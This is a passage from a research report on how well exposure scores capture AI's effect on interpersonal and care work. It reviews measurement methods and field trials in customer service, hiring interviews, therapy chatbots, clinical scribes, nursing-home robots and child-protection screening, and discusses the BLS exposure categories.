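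Gao and Huang acknowledge that their sequences underrepresent emotional labour, constant vigilance and unspoken adaptation, which are hard to describe as steps. No workers helped write the sequences. Human judges reviewed 150 of the finished steps, but checked only the label for the kind of intelligence each step needs. The models could therefore agree perfectly on how people usually write about baths without capturing how aides give them.

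Another problem is that one of Gao and Huang's labels for the steps, "Human-Bound," combines work that depends on relationships with work that needs a person to take responsibility. A nurse calming a patient and an official signing a permit could both belong there, although AI might affect them differently. A better voice system could help calm the patient, but only a change in the law would remove the need for the official's signature.

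Splitting an activity into steps helps most when the interpersonal step is fairly self-contained, as it is for the plumber, and does the most harm when the relationship is part of the whole activity. Letting one step overlap others and asking aides to correct the sequence would partly fix this.

### Watching the work

The sociologist Allison Pugh started instead from the relationship between workers and the people they serve. For her 2024 book *The Last Human Job*, she conducted more than a hundred in-depth interviews and spent hundreds of hours observing people at work. The people she studied included therapists, doctors, teachers, chaplains, caregivers and hairdressers, whose occupations are far apart in official classifications.

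Pugh calls what they have in common connective labour. The worker forms an emotional understanding of another person and reflects it back so that the person feels seen, which helps produce a result such as learning or recovery. The definition covers much of care and nearly all the interpersonal judgement relevant to this subject. It also treats the work as mutual, which is hard to capture in a task list.

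Suppose an aide thinks her client is refusing the bath because the room is cold. She turns up the heating, but sees from his face that she has guessed wrong. He eventually says that his wife used to help him wash. On a task list, this would appear as the aide "providing emotional support", but the two of them reached the understanding together, partly through her wrong guess. The list would also omit that next week's bath will be easier because of this conversation.

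Pugh describes how scripts, checklists and record-keeping can squeeze out this kind of connection, so measuring it could do harm. If an agency added "build trust" to its list of tasks, with a box to tick after each visit, it might collect better data but make the visits worse.

Pugh's method captures more of the work than any survey does. But she chose people to explore a kind of work, not to represent the labour force, so her results can't show how common connective labour is, how much time it takes, or whether aides do more of it than nurses. Scaling the method up would also be expensive. At TaskNet's rate of about 22 interviews per occupation, covering all of O*NET would take roughly 20,000 interviews, plus observation of visits.

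### Scoring human capacities

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT have tried to put numbers on the capacities that they think AI will find hardest to replace. Their index is called EPOCH, after the initials of five groups. Ranjit and colleagues turned each group into a survey question:

| Group | What workers rated |
|---|---|
| Empathy and emotional intelligence | Recognising and responding to others' emotions |
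| Presence, networking and connectedness | Benefit from meeting in person, non-verbal cues or spontaneous contact |
| Opinion, judgement and ethics | Moral reasoning, accountability or subjective judgement |
| Creativity and imagination | New ideas beyond standard procedures |
| Hope, vision and leadership | Setting direction, motivating others or persevering towards a goal |

Empathy is close to interpersonal judgement. Of the five, opinion is the nearest to discretion, although an aide can face a moral question without having the authority to settle it. A total of the five scores would probably favour executives, because it would include leadership and vision, much as the Dictionary's grade for work with people favoured managers. The separate scores would be more useful than the total for measuring care work.

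Loaiza and Rigobon apply their index to O*NET's task descriptions, so it captures empathy only where the wording suggests it. Someone rating "Bathe patients" might give it a low score for empathy and a high one for presence. Human ratings would help, but using a language model to extend them to more tasks may not. In the survey by Ranjit and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings rarely differed from human ratings by two points or more, but gaps that large were most common on the EPOCH questions.

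The OECD grades AI instead of jobs. Its AI Capability Indicators rate nine abilities on a five-level scale, with human-like performance at the top. In 2025 the OECD placed AI at level 2 for social interaction, which roughly means it can pick up basic emotional signals and adapt a little from experience. The grade described systems from around the end of 2024, so it is probably out of date.

Using the scale to estimate exposure also requires deciding what level each job needs. Putka and colleagues note that the OECD has illustrated how to link the indicators to tasks and occupations, but that to their knowledge nobody has yet done so for a large number of them. Assigning a level to an aide's job would be difficult because the aide may need level 2 with a cheerful client and level 5 with a frightened one, and an average would not accurately describe either visit.

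### O*NET's proposed indices

Putka and colleagues propose that O*NET rate jobs and AI together. Four of their 16 indices concern contextual performance alone. Two of the four cover individual behaviours, such as helping a new colleague settle in. One would measure whether AI could do the behaviour without human approval, and the other whether AI could help a person do it. The remaining two would measure the same things for all of an occupation's contextual behaviours as a set.

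Several language models would produce every rating. Each would answer the same prompt several times, and O*NET would average each model's answers, then average across models. The prompt would define AI, describe the behaviour and set out the rating scale. It might also include a background paper on the current state of AI, which a language model could write. Models would also write the lists of behaviours, so nobody who does the job would need to take part.

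One argument for using a language model to make these ratings is that it has at least read about both jobs and AI. People who know a job well often know little about AI, and AI experts know little about most jobs. Putka and colleagues point out that averaging many human ratings removes individual quirks but not a gap in knowledge that all the raters share. O*NET could also have the model repeat the ratings whenever AI improved, at a lower cost than any panel of experts could.

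But different language models can also have the same gaps, as Gao and Huang acknowledge of their own method. The planned reliability checks would measure how much ratings vary between models and between runs of the same model, so they would not detect a mistake common to all the ratings. O*NET's eight analysts can likewise agree on a rating that is wrong.

The reviewers also plan to test whether the indices relate to one another and to earlier scores as theory predicts. For instance, ratings of contextual performance should differ from ratings of tasks. This test would catch an index that was mostly noise. It is a weaker test of whether AI affects contextual performance less, because the models' training data probably includes many claims that human qualities are safe from AI, and the models may repeat them. Ratings by independent experts would help, but the plan includes them for only some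 of the indices.

Another proposed index may prove more useful for care work. It would rate whether AI can show each skill, presumably including Social Perceptiveness, at the level an occupation requires. It would therefore test AI's social skill instead of assuming it, but the level scales it uses favour prestigious settings.

O*NET already surveys workers, so the cheapest improvement might be to add a few questions to that survey. The new questions could cover, for selected tasks, how free the worker is to decide what to do and how much the result depends on the other person's reaction. Language models could still rate what AI can do, but they would start from workers' answers.

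| Method | Unit | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker surveys such as GAISI | One worker's job | Ask everyone about feelings and care | Broad items; a third of working time |
| WORKBank and ratings of meaning | Task | Workers judge human involvement and freedom | Computer-based tasks |
| Job advertisements | Phrase in an advertisement | Monthly, with variation inside a job title | Employers name traits, not the work |
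| Occupational Requirements Survey | Sampled job | Trained interviewers | Little detail on dealing with people |
| Micro-actions | Step within an activity | Reveal hidden interpersonal steps | Break up work that runs throughout |
| Pugh's interviews and observation | Relationship | Fullest account of interpersonal judgement | No frequencies or scores |
| EPOCH | Task | Separates empathy from judgement | Depends on O*NET's wording |
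| OECD scale | AI ability | Grades social ability directly | No link to most jobs |
| O*NET's contextual indices | Behaviour or occupation | Cheap to update; cover work beyond tasks | AI writes the list and rates it |

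## Field evidence on AI in service, care, counselling and casework

Every exposure score depends on a guess by a worker, an analyst or a language model about what AI could do in a job. Some employers and clinics have tested such guesses by giving AI to some of their staff or clients, often at random, and comparing them with the rest. The trials cover only a few interpersonal jobs, and most lasted weeks or months. But unlike exposure scores, they can show whether AI did some of the work itself or changed how people did it.

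### Suggested replies in customer service

In the best-known study of AI in an interpersonal job, the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer support agents as a company gradually gave them an AI assistant. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents resolved about 14% more issues per hour with the assistant. The 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 agents, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, the most skilled gained little, and fewer agents quit.

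This is one of the tools that Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to imagine when judging whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Resolving 14% more issues per hour means spending about 12% less time on each, which is a noticeable change to the job but far less than half. It was an early tool, and a newer one might save more.

A later trial measured quality as well as speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 first-year agents at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, who handled returns, refunds and similar problems by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they used them in about 22% of chats.

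| Outcome | Effect of having access | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of dissatisfied customers | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column gives the estimated effect of an agent going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. It is roughly the effect of access divided by the increase in use that access produced.

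Customers were happier, but they came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited authority. Alibaba's rules fix which remedies an agent may offer, and the AI assistant didn't change those rules. For example, an agent with the tool could explain a refusal sooner and more clearly, but couldn't grant the refund.

Much of a chat's length is also outside the agent's control. Customers' pauses took up 261 seconds of the average 466-second chat, so even an agent who answered instantly could not have halved its length. A rater who imagines a language model writing the replies may easily forget that the customer also needs time to reply. Agents used these pauses to talk to other customers, and typically had two or three chats open at once.

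The effects varied widely between agents. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had started with the lowest ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often. When these agents used the tool, they spent longer in other chats and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted a way of working that had been effective for them.

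The rating figures may exaggerate this contrast. Ni and colleagues grouped agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks, and agents with unusually poor ratings one month tend to improve the next, with or without a tool. Comparing them with control agents from the same group would remove this rebound. But in the lowest group, the ratings of agents with the tool rose by 0.80 points in total, almost the same as the estimated effect. That would mean the control agents in the group hardly improved, which would be surprising. The slower replies are better evidence of disruption because the researchers did not group agents by speed, although the estimate for time spent in other chats is imprecise.

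In the published version of the Brynjolfsson study, by contrast, customer satisfaction and resolution rates changed little on average. Both studies found that AI speeds up support work and helps weaker agents most, but their results differ on whether customers notice. Neither shows that agents solved more of customers' problems with AI.

### AI interviewers and human recruiters

Customer service agents stayed in the conversation and could reject AI's suggestions, whereas *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested what happens when AI holds the conversation alone. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants, a person interviewed others, and a third group could choose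 between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every applicant's interview and test score and decided whom to hire.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports 67,056 eligible applications in the experiment's randomisation and 53,660 in its direct comparison of AI and human interviewers. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes figures showing that they were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it after 30 days. Professional recruiters had not expected these results.

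The retention figure is a share of all applicants, and it rose by about as much as the share who started work. The extra recruits therefore stayed about as often as other recruits, and AI interviews did not select people who stay longer. Jabarian and Henkel also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

Their explanation is that AI interviews were more consistent. One human interviewer may forget a question and another may cut a nervous applicant short, which makes it harder for a recruiter to compare applicants. The AI covered the same topics in each interview but still responded to what the applicant said, and the transcripts contained more information relevant to hiring.

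The AI interviews also had drawbacks. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, about 7% of them had technical problems, and applicants found the voice less natural. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, which offset part of the time they saved by not conducting it. Still, nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked AI, perhaps because it was easier to schedule.

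Interviewing is the clearest case of an interpersonal task that exposure scores rate too low. All seven language models in *Who Counts as Exposed?* gave an exposure score of zero to interviewing people and keeping track of their answers. Yet AI conducted the whole interview for these jobs, and the results improved.

But "interview" covers very different kinds of work. The interviews in this trial were short first conversations meant to collect comparable information from thousands of people. A social worker who asks a boy about his bruises is also interviewing, but asking set questions in a set order would be a poor way to conduct that conversation. A corrected score for interviewing would need to distinguish between the two kinds, and a single task statement can't do that.

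The trial also separated the interview from the hiring decision. AI conducted the interview, and recruiters used the transcript to decide whom to hire. This limited their choice a little, because a recruiter who read something odd in a transcript had missed the chance to ask about it. For an entry-level job, that loss was apparently small compared with the gain in consistency.

### Chatbots as therapists

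Counselling is harder to automate than a first interview, because the conversation is supposed to change how the client feels. It is also one of the tasks that human and AI raters find hardest to score. Several trials now test whether a chatbot can reduce symptoms, though their results depend a lot on what the comparison groups received.

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). Symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Fast Feed's *The first trial of generative AI therapy shows it might help*. Users rated their trust in the chatbot as comparable to trust in a professional, according to Dartmouth's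 *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

The trial's comparison group was a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), so nobody in it saw a therapist. The trial therefore can't support Fast Feed's description of such chatbots as being as effective as human therapists. The 51% is also the total fall in symptoms, and some of the chatbot's users would probably have improved without it.

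A larger trial did compare a chatbot with human therapy. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. They also did better on well-being than the other two groups. Post-traumatic stress didn't differ among the three groups.

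The two anxiety figures imply that group therapy did no better than waiting. Kai therefore beat a treatment that had no visible effect on anxiety in this trial, which is a much weaker result than beating an effective therapy. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* (2026) reports that for depression, Kai did better than the waiting list but about as well as group therapy. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, includes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which would be a harder test.

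The most careful comparison with human therapists covers a smaller part of their work, writing feedback on patients' exercises. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a trial of a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and face what they fear. In the usual version of the course, a therapist spends about 20 minutes a week writing feedback for each patient. Some of the trial's 263 adults received feedback from a person, and others received feedback drafted by a language model. A psychologist read every AI draft before it was sent and changed none of them.

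Patients with AI feedback ended the course 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale than those with human feedback, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 3.32 points would be too small to matter. Because they could not rule out a larger disadvantage, they could not conclude that AI feedback was as good. They had planned to enrol 480 people but stopped early, and little more than half of the patients with feedback completed the final questionnaire.

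Another group took the same course without feedback and improved about as much as the rest. The sample was too small to prove that feedback is useless, but the result makes the comparison less informative about therapists. If a weekly letter adds little to a good self-help course, AI can match the letter without coming close to matching what a therapist does in person.

The evidence on full conversations is mixed. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) compared text sessions with a chatbot, text sessions with trained psychology students, and no treatment among 90 young adults in China. Neither kind of session was clearly better than no treatment. Participants who had unknowingly talked to students reported more benefit than those who had talked to the chatbot, and found the sessions more flexible and personal. The chatbot used GPT-3.5,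 which was already old when the trial began.

Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports a similar difficulty in adapting to individuals. By contrast, Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes a study of 227 people in which specialised software reached or exceeded the top level of human performance. Twenty-two clinicians rated transcripts without knowing who had led the session. Limbic makes the software, and transcript ratings don't show whether patients got better. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* finds a moderate benefit for depression across ten trials with 1,301 people, but no benefit for anxiety across eight trials.

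### The rest of the therapist's job

Lower symptom scores are the main thing clients want from therapy, but producing them is only part of a therapist's job. Someone also has to decide whether a client is suitable for the treatment, notice that a client has become suicidal and act on it. In these trials, people did much of that work:

| Trial | What people did |
|---|---|
| Kai | A support team was on call at all hours, and the system alerted it to signs of acute distress |
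| Swedish feedback trial | Researchers excluded people at significant risk of suicide, and a psychologist read every AI message |
| Chinese chatbot trial | Psychotherapists interviewed applicants, and researchers watched every conversation and could step in |

EurekAlert! describes Kai's support team and reports that the researchers don't see AI as a substitute for human treatment, particularly for complex conditions. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work on Therabot, likewise sees no replacement for in-person care. In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), he argues for chatbots on the grounds that there are far too few therapists.

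An exposure score of zero for counselling is therefore too low. A chatbot can take a student with mild anxiety through useful exercises, and the student may get better. But marking the whole task statement as exposed would be wrong too, because the same statement covers a client who stops answering messages after a bad week. The trials mostly excluded such clients or had people ready to deal with them.

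### The same words from a person or a machine

A therapist or an aide may also be valuable simply because a person is paying attention. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), the psychologists Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues tested this by changing only who people believed had written a reply. According to Nautilus, about 1,000 people in one experiment wrote about a recent emotional experience, and AI wrote every reply. The half who believed a person had written theirs felt better after reading it.

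The researchers repeated the test in various forms across nine studies with over 6,000 people in all, according to a 2025 summary from the Hebrew University. People rated the same kind of reply as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person wrote it. The effect came mainly from replies that shared the writer's feelings or expressed care. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that people tend to rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones when they don't know the source, so the effect was not due to AI writing badly.

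In another experiment, 40% of participants said they were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply. That is easy to say in a study, and someone who is upset at midnight might choose differently. But participants consistently preferred a human whenever they wanted emotional engagement.

These results are relevant to the Eloundou rubric's question of whether recipients would notice or care about AI's help. Many people in distress evidently do care whether AI helped with a reply to them, even when the wording is excellent, so a rater who sees only the text would rate AI too highly.

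AI assistance can have the same problem as replacement. Participants rated a reply as less empathic when they suspected that AI had helped a person write it, although nobody had told them that it had. Suppose an aide uses a chatbot to write a condolence card to a client whose husband has died. The card may be better than one the aide would have written alone, but it could mean less to the client if she guesses that the aide used a chatbot. An augmentation score would measure only the improvement in the writing.

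In the Swedish trial, however, the label had no detectable effect on symptoms. Of the patients who received feedback, Hlynsson and colleagues misled half about whether a human or an AI had written it. Before treatment, 74% of people had rated human feedback as more credible. Neither the true source nor the stated one clearly affected anxiety or patients' bond with the feedback writer.

That trial is a weak test of the label, because many patients didn't believe what they were told about who wrote their feedback. On a scale where 100 meant certainly human, patients told that a person had written it gave an average rating of only 47, against 27 for those told it was AI. The two results may also be compatible, because feedback on an exercise is useful if the advice is right, whoever wrote it, while comfort after a death depends more on someone having made the effort. Whether AI can provide "emotional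 support" depends partly on which of these the term refers to in a task statement.

### Writing up the visit

Record-keeping is the most important task listed for home health aides and the most obvious candidate for AI in care work. Clinics have tested this with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In a simulation of primary care, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that notes took 36% of a consultation without a scribe and 11% with one. That is a 69% reduction, so note-writing would easily meet the rubric's threshold of halving the time.

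AI scribes have saved much less time in real clinics. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual method. Using data on 72,000 patient visits, 24x7 reports that one of the scribes cut the time spent on notes by nearly 10%. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day in another trial, which introduced scribes to groups of clinicians at different times.

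The gap between 69% and 10% is a reason to be cautious about relying on imagined time savings. In simulated consultations, clinicians start with a blank note and use the tool every time. In real clinics, they may already have templates, forget to switch the scribe on, or spend time correcting its output. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, reports low confidence that scribes save time at all, because the results vary so much between studies.

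Less is known about whether patients get the time that doctors save. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* summarises a study of more than 1,800 clinicians, who saw an extra half a patient a week on average, so some of the saved time went to additional patients rather than longer visits. The UCLA trial was short and ran at one medical centre, and UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the researchers want longer studies that measure patients' experience.

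Time may be the wrong measure, though. A doctor who types while a patient talks is doing two tasks at once, so a scribe can improve the listening without shortening the visit. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. They reported paying better attention to patients, and the share with burnout fell from 52% to 39%. The study had no control group, and clinicians who like a new tool may overstate its benefits. But the trial with staggered starts also found less exhaustion and less emotional withdrawal from other people at work.

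An exposure score would count an AI scribe as AI doing paperwork. If these reports are right, the scribe's main effect may be on the conversation, which is listed as a separate task and probably rated as unexposed. The same could happen in home care, where an aide who doesn't have to remember everything for the record could pay more attention to the client while bathing them. Or the agency could use the time saved to add a visit, leaving the aide more rushed than before.

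### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Robots can help with the physical part of care, and Japan's nursing homes have used them long enough for researchers to study their effects on staff. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) uses data collected from individual homes over time, including which robots they had and what tasks these performed. The robots included machines that monitor residents and, according to APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers*, aids for lifting and moving them. Most of these machines are simpler than a humanoid robot that could bathe someone.

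Care homes that adopted robots employed more people and found it easier to keep them. The relationship was strongest for care workers on non-regular contracts, and for monitoring robots. As robots took on more of a task, staff moved their effort to what the researchers call "human touch" tasks. These homes also restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers (bedsores).

In a summary of the same study for the Cato Institute, however, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more than they safely could. A worker who helps a resident to the toilet also judges whether that person is steady enough to stand that day, and nobody makes that judgment if a machine provides only the physical support.

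Well-run homes might both buy robots and keep their staff, so a simple comparison can't prove that the robots were responsible. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) address this by using differences in robot subsidies between areas. If the subsidies affected staffing only by making robots cheaper, differences in staffing that follow the subsidies are due to the robots. This method also suggests that robots increased the employment of care workers and nurses and made it easier to retain staff.

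Some of the gains were in flexible jobs, and the 2021 version of the study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that the monthly wages of regular nurses fell. They see this as consistent with a lighter workload, but the nurses may still have been worse off, and a count of jobs alone would not show the fall in pay. Japan also has a severe shortage of care workers, so homes had vacancies to fill. Homes with plenty of applicants might have used the same robots to employ fewer people.

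Stanford University (2026) describes the study, published in August 2026, as evidence that robots can ease staff shortages without necessarily displacing workers. The study also gives reason for caution about scoring lifting or monitoring as a self-contained task, because the robots did some of both, but the homes kept their staff and changed their duties.

### A risk score in child protection

Social workers who screen reports of child abuse have more discretion than an aide or a customer service agent, and their mistakes can lead to a child's death. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. They had a few minutes for each report and investigated about 30% of them.

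For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score showed the estimated chance that the child would be in foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. A fairly simple statistical model, not a language model, calculated the score from the family's past contact with child protection and other services. The workers could have looked up nearly all of this information themselves. The model didn't use the new report that the team had met to discuss.

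The trial followed 4,681 children over 17 months. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result only just distinguishable from chance. The teams investigated as many families as before, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate.

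Investigations shifted towards children at greater risk of harm, but the workers weren't simply following the score, because they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, they talked more about things it didn't cover, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from searching through old records, so they could focus more on the new allegation.

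In this trial, the tool informed the worker's choice without replacing it, because the team still had to agree on every case and could ignore the score. A county could use the same software to narrow discretion by requiring an investigation above a certain score. Grimon and Mills estimate that such a rule, or leaving the decision to the algorithm alone, would have done worse than the teams did with the score. They calculated this instead of testing it because the law would not have allowed a trial without human decisions.

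The strongest result is also the least certain. The share of children in the worst 1% for hospital visits was 60% lower when the team had the score, but that is a drop from roughly 1.5% to 0.6%, or a few dozen children at most. The researchers had not planned this comparison. Hospital records also miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit. The county is richer and whiter than most of the country, and the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the finding that the score reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families needs a larger test.

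A score based on time saved would have missed nearly all of this. Grimon and Mills mention that when Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied a similar tool elsewhere, teams spent only slightly less time on their discussions. Deciding which families to visit would therefore count as unexposed under the halving test, even though the software appears to have changed which children got help.

AI that drafts case records could affect discretion less visibly. Doctors' notes are mostly used at the next appointment, but a social worker's account of a visit can become evidence in court, and choosing what to include is part of the judgement. A tool's summary of a visit might leave out that the mother spoke freely only after her boyfriend left the room, and the worker might not notice. Trials of AI scribes in clinics measure time and burnout. They don't test whether social workers who edit a draft reach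 the same decisions as those who write the record themselves. A fair test would give both groups the same visits and compare their decisions as well as their notes.

### Where the trials disagree with the scores

The scores were wrong in both directions, and sometimes about the same job:

| Task | Usual treatment in exposure scores | Result in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| First interviews for entry-level jobs | Often zero, as live interaction | More exposed: AI held the interview and people decided |
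| Exercises for mild anxiety or depression | Unclear; zero if raters apply the interaction rule | More exposed: symptoms fell in some trials |
| Comforting someone | Unclear; high if raters judge only the words | Less exposed: people valued the same words less from AI |
| Resolving a customer's problem | Exposed once software is available | Less exposed: modest time savings, and problems recurred as often |
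| Writing notes on a visit | Exposed | Less exposed in minutes; may improve attention to patients |
| Lifting and watching nursing home residents | Mostly unexposed | Reorganised: staff moved to other care tasks |
| Choosing which families to investigate | Unclear; little time to save | Reorganised: the score changed what teams discussed |

The interpersonal tasks that AI did best had a standard form and produced a result that someone could use later, such as an interview transcript. AI was a worse substitute where the client wanted a particular person's attention, or where the worker's authority decided the outcome. Task statements rarely record either condition. They use almost the same wording for interviewing an applicant and interviewing a frightened child, and for advising a client on breathing exercises and sitting with a newly widowed client.

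The trials don't show how using AI affects workers' own skills. Taobao's agents were new to the job, and the assistant did much of the diagnosing for them. They may have learned from its suggestions, or they may have missed the practice they needed to become good at diagnosing problems themselves. Four weeks was too short to tell, and Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, which left no control group for a longer comparison. The Colorado county also made its risk score available for every family after its trial.

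## Exposure scores as forecasts of employment in interpersonal occupations

The workplace trials lasted weeks or months and mostly followed people who already had jobs. Governments and school leavers usually want to know how many of those jobs will exist in ten years. An exposure score alone can't predict that, because the number of jobs also depends on adoption, cost, demand, regulation and new work.

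### From a score to a number of jobs

Suppose that home care agencies in one region employ 1,000 aides, who spend a fifth of their time on records. AI could halve that, which would save 10% of an aide's hours. A simple forecast would be:

Future jobs = current jobs × (1 + growth in demand) × (1 − time saved × share of aides using AI)

If half of the aides use AI and demand for care stays flat, the region will need 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 aides. If demand grows by 15%, it will need 1,000 × 1.15 × 0.95, or about 1,090. The job's exposure is the same in both cases, but forecast employment falls by 5% in the first and rises by 9% in the second.

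Cost and regulation affect how many aides use AI and what agencies do with the time saved. Robots could do a lot of physical work, but Anthropic estimates that they are rarely cheaper than people. A state minimum for staff per resident would prevent a nursing home from cutting jobs even if AI saved time. Someone may also have to check the records that AI writes, which would use up some of the time saved.

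Hampole and colleagues found this kind of offset in firm data from 2010 to 2023. Demand for labour fell in the tasks most exposed to AI, but the overall effect on employment was modest because firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour elsewhere. They used firms' historical hiring links with universities to help establish that AI caused these changes.

The offset may be weaker in home care. A software company that becomes more productive can cut its prices and sell more, but a home care agency that relies on a public programme can sell more visits only if the programme pays for them. The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before chatbots.

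Which tasks AI takes over also matters. *AI Exposure Scores* describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries, which separated automation that raises the expertise a job needs from automation that lowers it. According to *AI Exposure Scores*, only automation that lowers the expertise needed predicted wage stagnation and job loss. An exposure score counts both kinds the same way.

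### The 2023 scores in policy documents

Policy documents often use exposure scores without stating these assumptions. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) lists the IMF, the OECD and the European Parliament among the bodies that have cited the Eloundou study, and reports that US Senate proposals also refer to it. The study's most widely repeated figure is that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

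That figure describes American jobs and a language model from early 2023. Researchers in other countries have to match American job titles to their own. *AI Exposure Scores* gives the examples of a Danish study that could cover only the occupations with a clean match and a British one that had to assume matched titles meant the same work. Care jobs may be particularly hard to match, since countries divide the work between nurses and aides differently.

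The scores also depend on which model assigns them. Yin and colleagues repeated the Eloundou method with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work, such as nursing.

Some official uses go further than the scores justify. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) labeled occupations "AI-vulnerable" if they combined high exposure with low performance requirements in the AI-related parts of the job. It described them as only potentially vulnerable, but the label is easy to repeat without that qualification. California's Employment Development Department plans to combine exposure measures with state employment data, which is safer because the data can show whether the jobs are changing.

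### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began publishing its own exposure categories alongside its ten-year employment projections. According to TechInformed, the categories combine five outside measures. Three compare AI's capabilities with the tasks or abilities that jobs require. The other two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. BLS rates each occupation's exposure as low, moderate, high or very high relative to other occupations.

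The top category contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, so the four categories may be quartiles of a ranking. If so, a quarter of occupations would have "very high" exposure no matter how little AI could do.

BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) warns against reading a category as a forecast of adoption or replacement. The theoretical measures assume AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five cover only language. All of them treat a job as a set of independent parts.

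Including records of AI use in exposure scores creates another problem for care work. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) points out that such records can severely understate what AI could do in sectors that are slow to adopt it. Home care aides could look less exposed because their agency hasn't bought any software.

Customer service representatives are in the very high category. For other interpersonal jobs, the ranking used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is a rough guide. It splits occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β ratings from the Eloundou study. This ranking differs from the Bureau's, though the two probably share some data. The last column gives the projected growth of each job's broad group between 2025 and 2035, from BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026).

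| Occupation | Fifth by β (5 = most exposed) | Occupational group | Projected growth of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aides | 1 | Healthcare support | 13.3% |
| Nursing assistants; personal care aides | 2 | Healthcare support | 13.3% |
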